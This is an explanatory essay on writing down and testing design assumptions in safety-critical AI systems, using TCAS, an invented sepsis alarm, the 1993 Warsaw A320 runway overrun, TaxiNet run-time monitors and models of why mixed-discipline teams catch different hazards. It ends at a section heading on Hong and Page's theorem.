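# Multidisciplinary teams and explicit design assumptions in safety-critical AI

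## What a design assumption is and who needs to see it

Safety-critical systems are those whose failure or misuse can kill, injure or do comparable harm. Examples include aircraft controls, infusion pumps and software that tells hospital staff which patients are getting worse. A growing number of these systems contain artificial intelligence (AI), usually machine learning, where a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The people who build such a system have to make many assumptions about the place where it will work, such as that a driver will look up when a warning sounds, or that next year's patients will be much like last year's. If one of these assumptions is false, somebody can get hurt even when every part of the system works as designed.

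Engineers and safety researchers recommend writing design assumptions down and testing them. They also recommend building the system with a team that combines knowledge of engineering, human behaviour and the work the system will be used for, in the hope that somebody will question what the others take for granted. Both ideas are older than modern machine learning, and much of the vocabulary comes from aviation and military planning.

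### Assumptions, requirements, limitations and risks

A design assumption is something the designers take to be true about users, surroundings, data or the operating organisation, and on which a safety claim depends. Designers believe many things that have no bearing on safety, so limiting assumptions to those that support a safety claim keeps the list manageable. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, an assumption is important if its negation would significantly change the plan (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993). Designers can apply the same test to a machine by asking whether anyone would still call the system safe if a given belief were false.

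People often confuse assumptions with requirements, limitations and risks. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of finding hazards, show all four side by side in the specification of TCAS, a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend:

- A requirement is what the system must achieve. TCAS must protect any two aircraft that approach each other horizontally at up to 1,200 knots.
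- The design assumption underneath that figure is that commercial aircraft fly at 600 knots at most, so that two of them meeting head-on close at 1,200.
- A known limitation is something the designers know the system cannot do. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio unit that reports its identity and altitude.
- A risk is a possible harm, which engineers usually rank by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. TCAS gives no advice if a pilot switches it on in the middle of a conflict, and the designers accepted that risk.

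Accepting that last risk makes sense only if pilots normally switch TCAS on before take-off, a further assumption that an audit can check. Limitations and accepted risks often contain hidden assumptions like this one. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine learning practitioners and found that an assumption can also become a requirement once somebody with authority vouches for it, or a limitation once practical constraints discourage a closer look. In both cases, nobody is then expected to check it.

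An assumption also differs from an uncertainty. A team that does not know how fast nurses answer alerts has an uncertainty, and it makes an assumption when it writes "ten minutes" into the design. *An Exploratory Study on Automatic Identification of Assumptions* (2024) describes making an assumption as a way of dealing with an uncertainty. It also notes that an assumption can hold in one project and fail in another, or hold for years and then stop being true.

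### Four kinds of assumption

It helps to sort design assumptions by what they are about, because different people know the facts in each case.

Some design assumptions are about users and operators. TCAS has a setting that silences its climb and descend instructions, and its designers assumed pilots would use this setting only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways.

Other assumptions concern physical surroundings. Google Health researchers studied their own system for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics across Thailand and found that room lighting affected the quality of the photographs it needed and that slow internet connections caused backlogs. The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF, 2021), in *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, uses the case to illustrate problems that emerge only when a system is used in real clinics.

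Designers who use machine learning assume that the training data resemble the cases the model will meet in use. A pedestrian detector trained on pictures of dry streets in daylight rests on an assumption about rain and darkness, whether or not its designers thought about either.

The last kind of assumption concerns the operating organisation, which runs the system after delivery and has to answer its warnings, maintain it and keep enough staff on duty. The TCAS designers assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow the device when an air traffic controller gave a conflicting instruction. Leveson and Thomas report that one airline had not provided this training for a long time before a midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, and that apparently either nobody was responsible for checking or whoever was responsible was not doing it.

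### An invented example: the sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an uncontrolled immune response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Sepsis that begins in hospital complicates about 1 in 200 stays and kills more than 30% of those patients, according to figures in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, a trial protocol. Early treatment helps, but ward staff often start it late.

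Imagine an alarm for this problem. A machine learning model reads each patient's temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood results from the hospital's electronic record and calculates a score. When the score passes a threshold, the software sends a message to the phone of the nurse looking after that patient. The requirement is that a clinician assesses every ward patient with signs of sepsis within half an hour. Five of the assumptions behind a claim that the alarm meets it are these:

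1. A nurse sees the alert within ten minutes.
2. Nurses keep checking patients about whom the alarm has stayed silent.
3. The wireless network reaches every bed.
4. Patients on these wards resemble the patients in the records from which the model learned.
5. A doctor is free to come at any hour of the week.

The first two assumptions are about users, the third about surroundings, the fourth about data and the fifth about the organisation. The alarm is fictional but ordinary. Saudi investigators tested a simpler one, which used a fixed scoring rule instead of machine learning, on 45 hospital wards in a trial with about 60,000 adults. According to NEJM Journal Watch, each alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, and the investigators expected staff to acknowledge it.

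### Stated or unstated, tested or untested

For any design assumption, it matters whether anybody has written it down and whether anybody has checked it against the facts. Either can happen without the other.

| | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | The design document gives ten minutes, and the team has timed nurses on these wards. | The document gives ten minutes. Nobody has timed anyone. |
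| **Unstated** | Nobody wrote that the network reaches every bed, but a month's trial happened to show that it does. | Nobody wrote it, and nobody has looked. |

A hidden assumption (bottom row) is one that nobody has written down, so nobody is assigned to check it. Even if a trial happened to test it, no one will know to repeat the check when the ward moves to another building.

Writing an assumption down does not make it true. The Goal Structuring Notation is a widely used engineering notation for drawing a safety argument as a diagram, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) defines the symbol for an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Its example reads "All credible hazards have been identified", and the argument beside it claims safety because the designers have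 eliminated every hazard. Readers can see the assumption, but the argument still fails if the assumption is false.

The ten-minute figure in the sepsis alarm is just as easy to write down and get wrong. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, Joshi, Ashrafian and colleagues (2022) fitted 50 surgical patients at one English hospital with sensors that sent alerts to nurses' phones. The nurses had been trained, and an unanswered alert triggered a reminder after 15 minutes and went to the senior nurse after 30. Staff acknowledged 27 of 51 alerts, after 154 minutes on average. The separate averages for pulse, breathing and temperature are all somewhat higher than this, so the figures cannot all be right, but every one exceeds two and a half hours. The study is small, and a nurse may have gone to the bedside without touching the phone, but a team that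 had read these measurements would still need to justify writing "ten minutes".

Tests also go out of date. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers judged a catalyst inert in the 1970s and kept designing plants on that assumption after the catalyst's composition had changed and two explosions had occurred. A written list of assumptions is also rarely complete. Dewar and colleagues warn that even after an organisation has written down its assumptions, others become evident only "upon reflection and study".

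### Hazards and the case for safety

Engineers look for dangerous assumptions while looking for hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system, including the people in it, that can lead to harm when combined with bad conditions around it. For the sepsis alarm, the hazard is that a patient with signs of sepsis is on the ward and no clinician is assessing them. Possible causes include a wrong score from the model and a phone left in a drawer. Some patients escape harm because they fight off the infection or a passing doctor notices, but with a fast-moving infection, this state will end in harm.

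Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards and their causes before harm occurs. An analyst can work forwards, asking what would happen if a given score were wrong, or backwards, asking what could leave the patient unassessed. *Safety*, a chapter in Christian Kästner's textbook on machine learning products, recommends combining both directions and warns that no technique guarantees a complete list of hazards. Analysts using STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, look for unsafe commands and missing feedback between people and machines.

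Designers can narrow the problem by defining an operational design domain, a term from automated driving. The domain states the conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as places, weather, traffic or users. The alarm's domain might be "adults on general wards, excluding maternity and intensive care". This records some assumptions, but someone still has to make sure the hospital does not use the alarm in the maternity unit.

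A safety case brings this material together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. A reader of the alarm's safety case should be able to trace the claim that septic patients get a timely assessment back to the model's test results, the network survey and the nurses' response times. Any supporting statement that has no evidence behind it is an untested assumption.

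### What four people would notice

A multidisciplinary team has members with different professional knowledge. This differs from demographic diversity, since a team of mixed age, sex and nationality may consist entirely of programmers.

A machine learning engineer who reviews the sepsis alarm will notice the fourth assumption first. The engineer will ask which hospitals supplied the training records, whether those records include patients whose sepsis staff missed, and whether the scores will drift if the laboratory changes its equipment.

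A safety engineer would worry that if the server crashes, the nurse's phone will show nothing, just as it does on a quiet night. Suppose the designers add a backup that sends unanswered alerts to the nurse in charge. Both phones use the same wireless network, so a network fault would stop alerts from reaching either one. Leveson and Thomas single out the belief that backups fail independently, which many accidents have contradicted.

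Human factors specialists study how people perceive, decide and act with equipment, and design equipment to suit them. A specialist would ask how many alerts arrive in a shift and how many justify a visit to the bedside. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that in a children's intensive care unit, 895 automated alerts led to 503 completed nurse checks, and the nurse's own score reached the level of concern in only 40 of those checks. A nurse who has found nothing at nine bedsides out of ten has a sensible reason to finish the drug round before visiting the next. Many of the junior doctors surveyed for *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) found existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. The specialist would also raise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's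 output without checking it enough. This bears on the second assumption, because a nurse may come to treat a silent phone as a sign that the patient is well.

The ward nurse is the team's domain expert, someone who knows the work in which the system will be used, and could point to something missing from the list of five. The model uses data from the electronic record, so the design depends on measurements being entered there promptly. Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2024), in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, interviewed 13 nurses and 9 senior doctors and watched staff at work. When no computer was free, staff wrote patients' readings on paper and entered them later, which can delay the alarm. A nurse would probably also have predicted Joshi and colleagues' finding that, when staff did respond to an alert, the most common explanation they recorded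 was that the patient had been eating, talking or sleeping.

### Two claims

The case for the two remedies rests on two claims about the world, and each could be true without the other.

The first is that hidden assumptions cause failures. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the Army method, says that unwelcome surprises in an organisation often trace back to an assumption its leaders did not expect to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. Kästner's chapter likewise lists incorrect assumptions among the reasons accidents happen even when components are reliable. But an incorrect assumption isn't necessarily hidden. If most harmful assumptions were already written down but never tested, writing down more of them will achieve little by itself.

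The second claim is that mixed teams find more hidden assumptions than teams from a single profession. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, concluding from the history of safety engineering that managing AI safety effectively requires approaches that cross disciplines and involve all levels of society. The sepsis alarm example cannot show whether mixed teams find more, since anyone who invents one can arrange for each specialist to find something in it. Evidence would have to come from giving the same system to a mixed team and a single-profession team and counting the assumptions each missed.

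## Theory: why a safety claim depends on facts outside the machine

Safety depends on what happens in the world, but designers control only the machine. In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave expressed this as a short formula, which engineers can use to work out which facts outside the machine a safety claim depends on.

### Requirement, specification and world

Jackson and Zave separate the machine, which developers are going to build, from the environment, the part of the real world that the project concerns. A requirement, R, is a condition that somebody wants to be true in the environment. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification, S, as a restricted kind of requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Something has to connect the two, and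 that is W, a set of facts about how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The formula is:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right can be proved from what is on its left. So if the world is as W describes and the machine meets S, then R is true. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to software students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

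For the sepsis alarm, R is that a clinician assesses the patient within half an hour. S can cover only scores and messages, because the software controls nothing beyond the nurse's phone. However the software is written, getting from "the phone receives a message" to "a clinician is at the bedside" requires a W about nurses. Looking back on the work, Zave writes of the environment's place in requirements that "it is the only thing".

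If W is false, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the real hospital, and a machine that meets S perfectly can violate R. A designer can also make almost any requirement provable by assuming more, for instance that nurses answer every alert at once. If the assumptions contradict one another, anything follows from them. The proof therefore supports a safety claim only as strongly as the evidence supports W.

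### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an earth embankment 90 metres beyond it. One pilot and one passenger died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw used the flight recorders to reconstruct the landing second by second in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

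An airliner slows down on landing with wheel brakes, ground spoilers (wing panels that rise and destroy lift) and thrust reversers (which redirect the engines' thrust forwards). Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could cause a crash, so the A320's software locked both until signals from the landing gear indicated a landing. The spoilers could deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed by a weight of at least 6,300 kg each, or if both sets of main wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if the shock absorbers were compressed.

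For the spoilers alone, and supposing that the pilots have selected them, the three parts of the argument are:

- R: the spoilers extend when the aeroplane is on the runway, and only then.
- S: the software extends the spoilers when weight compresses both shock absorbers or both sets of main wheels turn faster than 72 knots, and only then.
- W: the aeroplane is on the runway when weight compresses both shock absorbers or both sets of main wheels turn faster than 72 knots, and only then.

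R follows from S and W because S links the spoilers to the signals and W links the signals to the runway. W contains two assumptions, that the signals never appear in the air and that they always appear on the ground, and the second was false at Warsaw.

| Time | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main wheels touch, at a ground speed of 170 knots |
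| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | Nose wheel touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left shock absorber compresses |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aeroplane leaves the runway at 72 knots |

For nine seconds the aeroplane was on the runway but neither signal was present. The software kept the spoilers down, as S required, but R was false. The pilots could not override the lock.

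Several things combined to make W false. The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and flew faster than normal as a precaution. They were also correcting for a crosswind by holding the right wing low, so the right wheels landed first. By then the wind had shifted and was blowing from behind them. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the landing from the official data plus estimates of some aerodynamic values. Leyman calculates that, at the speed of first contact, the wings were still carrying about 51 of the aeroplane's 59 tonnes. With so little weight on the worn tyres, the wheels skated over the flooded runway and did not spin up. Excess speed on a wet runway thus disabled both signals, even though they look like backups for each other.

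W also included an airspeed limit that does not appear in the braking rule. By Leyman's calculation, the logic worked at up to about 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots when they expected wind shear, which left a margin of 8 knots, but Lufthansa's manual let them add 20, which left only 3. The crew crossed the start of the runway about 29 knots fast. The safety of the braking logic therefore depended partly on how much extra speed an airline's manual allowed.

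The Warsaw commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The commission listed the braking design and thin guidance on landing distances as influences on the crew's actions. Leyman's figures suggest why arguing over a single cause is unhelpful. With everything else unchanged, immediate braking would have stopped the aeroplane after 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. Keeping to the 20 extra knots that Lufthansa allowed would instead have stopped it after 2,700 metres.

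The case shows that a correct machine can be unsafe when W is false. It is weaker evidence that hidden assumptions cause accidents, because the commission does not say whether anyone at Airbus had written this assumption down. The sources also disagree about S. In its narrative, the commission says the wheel brakes could not operate until wheel speed reached 72 knots, but in its technical description it says they did not depend on that condition. Leyman gives a different version of the spoiler rule, in which one main wheel on the ground is enough if it is turning fast. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, translated the flight manual's account of the brakes into a formal notation and found that this helped expose ambiguities and gaps.

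The phrase "on the runway" needs the same care. *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, the 1997 paper in which Zave and Jackson set out their framework, uses designations for this purpose. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on that paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic term about the environment means. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the field, reports Zave and Jackson's warning that vague terms lead to misreadings. Anyone writing a designation for "on the runway" has to decide whether an aircraft with only one wheel down counts. A pilot would know that this matters, since landing on one side first is a normal way to handle a crosswind.

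A different rule would still depend on W. Leyman notes that the larger A330 and A340 needed only one main leg and the nose leg on the ground. That rule would have released the spoilers at Warsaw about six seconds sooner, but it depends more on the other assumption, that the signals never appear while the aircraft is in the air. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override, which would depend on pilots using it only after landing.

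### What changes when a component is learned

The A320's rule fits into a sentence, so anybody who read it could ask when it would go wrong. A reviewer has no such sentence to read for a neural network that detects people on a railway track. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a person, which is why machine learning is used. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of Kästner's textbook, notes that it is often unclear what the correct prediction would be, and recommends treating a learned model as an unreliable component, any of whose predictions may be wrong.

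In the formula, S is incomplete, and developers use labelled examples to fill in what is missing. Each picture marked "person" specifies the correct output for that picture, but not for pictures that nobody collected.

The same examples also stand in for parts of W. The chapter describes a hypothetical driverless train whose model was trained on pictures of adults, with none of children or unicyclists. Anyone who relies on that model is in effect assuming that children stay off the track, an assumption that is implicit in the data set but not written down in any document.

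Test scores alone cannot show that a system is safe. A detector can be right 99.99% of the time and still consistently miss wheelchair users, according to the chapter. A score supports a safety claim only if the people on the track resemble those in the test pictures. That assumption belongs in W, but it is easy to leave out because a data set looks like an engineering component rather than a claim. A second model is a doubtful safeguard, since models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

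Designers can instead arrange the rest of the system so that safety depends less on the model. For example, driverless trains usually run on fenced track with doors along the platform edge, and few people get in front of them. In some cases, designers can work out exactly how well the model must perform.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists who check designs mathematically often have to deal with one component at a time. They write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. A serves the same purpose as W, except that it covers everything outside M, including other parts of the same machine.

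The notation lets an engineer split a proof in two. Suppose a system consists of M₁ and M₂. If M₁ ensures P under assumption A, and M₂ always makes A true, then the two together ensure P with no assumption left over:

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The sign ∥ means that the components run together, and "true" stands for an assumption that imposes no conditions. Normally an engineer has to come up with the assumption A. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) generate it automatically.

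Their example is an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. A camera photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network called TaxiNet estimates how far the aeroplane is from the centre line and how far its nose points away from it. A conventional controller reads the estimates and steers left, right or straight on. The aeroplane must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. M₁ is the controller together with the aeroplane's motion, and M₂ is the camera and the network. The method then runs as follows:

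1. The researchers write a simplified model of M₁. In the coarsest version, the aeroplane is left of the line, on it or right of it, and points left, straight or right, which gives the network nine possible readings.
2. They check the model with perfect readings. It never reaches an error, so any remaining danger comes from wrong readings.
3. They let the network give any reading at any moment, however absurd, and have the computer find every path that ends in an error.
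4. The computer works backwards from the errors. If a state leads to an error through steps that no reading can prevent, that state counts as an error too. So does any sequence of readings that might end in one.
5. The computer deletes the errors. What is left describes every sequence of readings that keeps the aeroplane safe.

The result is the weakest assumption, which rules out only readings that would lead to an error. If the network's readings satisfy it, the aeroplane stays on the taxiway, however the network produced them.

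Some wrong readings are harmless. The aeroplane starts on the line, pointing straight. If the network keeps giving the reading "left of the line, pointing right", it is wrong every time, but the controller goes straight on, which is correct. Other wrong readings must be corrected at the next step. If the network gives "left of the line, pointing straight", the controller turns right, and the aeroplane is then right of the line and heading outwards. The only acceptable next readings are the three that make the controller turn left.

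Păsăreanu and colleagues also turn the assumption into simple rules for the network alone, such as which of the nine readings are tolerable when the aeroplane is right of the line and pointing right. These rules supply part of the missing S and help the team's industrial partner work out what to require of the network.

The second half of the proof would show that the network always satisfies the assumption, but nobody can model the camera, the light and a large network precisely enough to complete it. The researchers instead use the assumption as a run-time monitor, a small program that follows the network's readings and aborts when a forbidden one arrives. The monitor has no access to the aeroplane's true position (if the system had that, it would not need the network), so they compute a stricter assumption that depends only on the readings. With nine possible readings, this assumption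 has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of M₁. With 303 readings, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model, and takes a laptop about 82 seconds to compute.

To estimate how often the monitor would stop the aeroplane, the researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. According to their published error rates, the network classifies an aeroplane that is left of the line as on the line 68% of the time. The chance that the monitor trips at some point approaches certainty as the journey gets longer, though it rises much more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. Stopping is acceptable on a taxiway, but an aeroplane about to land has no equally safe way to stop.

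The method needs a step-by-step model of the controller and the aeroplane's motion, and as the model becomes more detailed, the number of states can become too large for any computer to handle. More fundamentally, the guarantee depends on the model being true. The monitor in effect tracks the aeroplane from a known starting point by following the steering commands. If the aeroplane slides on an icy taxiway, its position no longer matches the model and the guarantee no longer holds. The method replaces an open question about a neural network with narrower questions about tyres, steering and starting position, which are easier to test but are still about W.

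### Looking for assumptions nobody wrote down

An algorithm can compute assumptions only about things already in its model. In *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, Harel, Aßmann and colleagues ask how to find the others. They are interested in assumptions that go unnoticed despite good practice, including reviews by people with diverse backgrounds. They call an assumption hidden if it is unwritten, or if it is written only in code or documents that the people affected will never see.

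They propose three ways of searching. In one, an analyst gathers everything written about the system, including sales brochures and the small print in the manual, and compares it with textbooks, standards and accounts of famous failures in the same field. The analyst then asks about any topic that appears in only one of the two sets.

Another approach, which seems the most promising of the three, is to generate questions from the structure of the design. Where a design divides things into separate groups, the analyst asks whether something could belong to two of them. For example, a traffic model might separate road users from stationary obstacles, but a house can be moved on a lorry. Where a design treats a change as instantaneous, the analyst asks what happens halfway through. An analyst who asked either question about the A320's division between "in the air" and "on the ground" would quickly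 think of an aeroplane with one wheel down.

The last is to read explanations. A fault report closed with the words "everything worked as expected" may describe a case where the user expected something else.

Harel and colleagues tried parts of this on ChatGPT, using GPT-4. They asked what the standard formulas for a pendulum assume, and it listed thirteen assumptions, including a rigid rod and no friction. It left out that the pivot stays still and that the pendulum swings in a single plane, but answered correctly when asked about those two points directly. The researchers concluded that a tool should always ask which points are fixed and how many dimensions the problem has. In another trial, they gave a simple description of a car as moving or standing, with its engine on or off, and asked what it might overlook. The answer had ten items, including wet roads and worn tyres.

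These experiments are rudimentary, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers did not count how many assumptions human reviewers would have found in the same material, and they knew the answers to the pendulum question beforehand. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so what it missed is a poor guide to what a current model would miss. Even so, ChatGPT had the knowledge in these trials and still needed somebody to ask the right question, a difficulty that people also face.

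### The objection that the list never ends

An obvious objection to writing down W is that the list of assumptions could go on indefinitely. The Warsaw landing also depended on gravity and on a solid, unobstructed runway, and each of these assumptions can be split into more. Harel and colleagues face the same problem with their generated questions, since asking about every pair of items in a large design may be impossible. They suggest sampling the pairs or picking the suspicious ones. They add that unstated assumptions often keep a design simple and cheap, so uncovering them all would not be worthwhile even if it were possible.

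James Dewar and colleagues at RAND addressed this problem with assumption-based planning. A planner should list only the assumptions whose failure would change the plan and that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. The A320's braking logic depends on gravity, but no plausible event will remove it. The colour of the runway lights may well change, but the braking logic does not depend on it. The assumption that the aircraft's weight will compress both shock absorbers soon after touchdown meets both conditions, because the spoilers depend on it and crosswinds, which are common, can make it false.

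The two tests rule out most of the endless list of assumptions. They help less with an assumption that nobody has thought of, because someone has to propose it before anyone can apply the tests to it. The tests are also easy to apply to Warsaw now that everyone knows which assumption failed.

The formula can supply some of the candidates. An engineer who writes down R and S for the spoilers and tries to derive one from the other will get stuck, because nothing in S mentions the runway. The missing step is W, "on the runway when the signals are present, and only then". The engineer can find W without having thought of water, crosswinds or worn tyres, and it covers every way the signals could fail to appear, including ways nobody has imagined. Păsăreanu and colleagues' algorithm does something similar for TaxiNet. When R and S are written down, logic can uncover assumptions the claim depends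 on, even if nobody had them in mind.

Logic does not help with Dewar's other test. Judging whether an aeroplane could plausibly run for nine seconds on a runway without giving either signal requires knowledge of weather, tyres and pilots' habits. An engineer who had never heard of one-wheel landings might read the relevant assumption and judge it safe. The endless part of the problem is now deciding which assumptions could fail, rather than listing them, and that takes people who know how the system's surroundings behave. Monitoring in service can catch some of the misjudgements afterwards.

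Neither test can detect a danger that R leaves out, because the derivation starts from R and the proof will look complete without it. For example, the two TaxiNet requirements concern the edge of the taxiway and the angle of the nose. An aeroplane could satisfy both, without ever tripping the monitor, and still roll into another aeroplane parked on the centre line.

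## Theory: why different disciplines should miss different hazards

Anyone who judges which assumptions could fail will overlook something. A second reviewer helps only by noticing what the first one missed. Software researchers modelled this problem mathematically in the 1980s to find out how often two separately written programs would fail on the same input.

### Why separately written programs fail together

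One defence against software faults is to have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions in parallel and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions will both fail on only one input in a million.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write a version from the same requirements, then ran a million automated tests on every version. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, reports that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption did not hold for the program in their experiment.

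Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered the explanation that some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, illustrate this with a flight control program, for which landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than flying level in calm air. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never spoke.

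Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

An engineer who assumes independence uses only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Separately written versions therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when the teams are kept fully apart.

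Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs hard. With one difficulty function for each method, A and B, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. It is negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B, and then the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues concede that programmers may seldom achieve negative covariance with two versions of a program, but they think it more plausible when people use two methods to look for faults in one program.

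### From programs to people who look for faults

The algebra is the same for fault-finding, except that θA(i) is now the chance that method A misses fault i. Littlewood and colleagues applied it to an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. Each student then looked for faults in two simulated signalling programs. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each program, taken from faults they had seen at signalling contractors. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

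| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In Program 2, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 28% of testers and 81% of checkers missed another. The covariance was negative, so the mixed pair did better than it would have if testers and checkers missed faults independently. In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair was still the best of the three pairings.

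The researchers calculated the figures for pairs from individual miss rates. Nobody worked in a pair, so the results don't show what happens when two people have to agree on a list. The checkers and testers were also students of the same subject with different training, a much smaller difference than the one between an engineer and a nurse.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two people using method A would do as well as two using method B, one of each will do better than either pair. Without that condition, a mixed pair can do worse than two people using the better method. The researchers projected their results onto a program with more of the faults that testers find easily. Two testers would miss 19.2% of its faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, even though the covariance was still negative.

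### A worked example

Suppose half the hazards in a new system concern the machine and half concern its users. Suppose also that an engineer finds 80% of the machine hazards and 20% of the user hazards, and a human factors specialist finds 20% and 80%. Each person working alone would find 50% of all the hazards.

A pair misses a hazard only if both members miss it:

| Pair | Machine hazards missed | User hazards missed | All hazards missed | All hazards found |
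|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 34% | 66% |
| Engineer and specialist | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 16% | 84% |

Each person misses half of the hazards, so if we ignore the two kinds of hazard and assume that misses are independent, a pair misses 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and finds 75%. That is 9 percentage points too high for the two engineers and 9 too low for the mixed pair. The differences come from the variance of the engineer's miss rates, which is 0.09, and the covariance between the engineer's and the specialist's miss rates, which is −0.09.

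The second engineer adds little. Together the two engineers find 96% of the machine hazards, but they still miss nearly two-thirds of the user hazards.

The mixed pair's lead also depends on the even split between machine and user hazards. If 80% of the hazards concerned the machine, both pairs would find 84% of all hazards. If 90% did, two engineers would find 90% and the mixed pair still 84%. A team choosing its members has not found the hazards yet, so it cannot know the split, but it can make a reasonable guess. For example, a sepsis alarm that works only if nurses respond to it probably has many user hazards.

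### When only one person sees the hazard

So far, the pair's list includes every hazard that either member found. Real teams discuss their findings and drop some. Suppose the pair always keeps a hazard that both members found, but keeps a hazard that only one of them found half the time. The one-half figure is also invented.

| Pair | Found by both | Found by one only | Left after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
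| Two engineers | 34% | 32% | 34% + 16% = 50% |
| Engineer and specialist | 16% | 68% | 16% + 34% = 50% |

When a pair keeps half the hazards that only one member found, the mixed pair loses its whole advantage, and neither pair does better than one person working alone. The same would happen to any pair whose members each find half the hazards, however much their findings overlap, because each finding adds half a hazard to the list on average. A hazard that only one member found is kept half the time, and a hazard that both found adds one hazard for two findings.

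At a lower retention rate, mixing disciplines becomes a disadvantage. If each pair keeps only a quarter of the hazards that just one member found, the two engineers end up with 42% of the hazards and the mixed pair with 33%.

The retention rate probably depends on whether colleagues can recognise a correct finding. An engineer can demonstrate a network fault by unplugging something, but a specialist who says that nurses will stop answering the alarm after a month has nothing comparable to show. *The more the merrier?* reports an experiment in which people who had failed to solve a puzzle were shown the correct solution. They accepted it 88% of the time for one type of puzzle and 36% for another, although the two types were about equally hard to solve. If those were retention rates, the mixed pair would win by 76% to 62% in the first case and lose by 40% to 46% in the second. Judging a puzzle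 alone is different from arguing about a hazard in a meeting, so the figures only indicate how widely the rate might vary.

### Hong and Page's theorem

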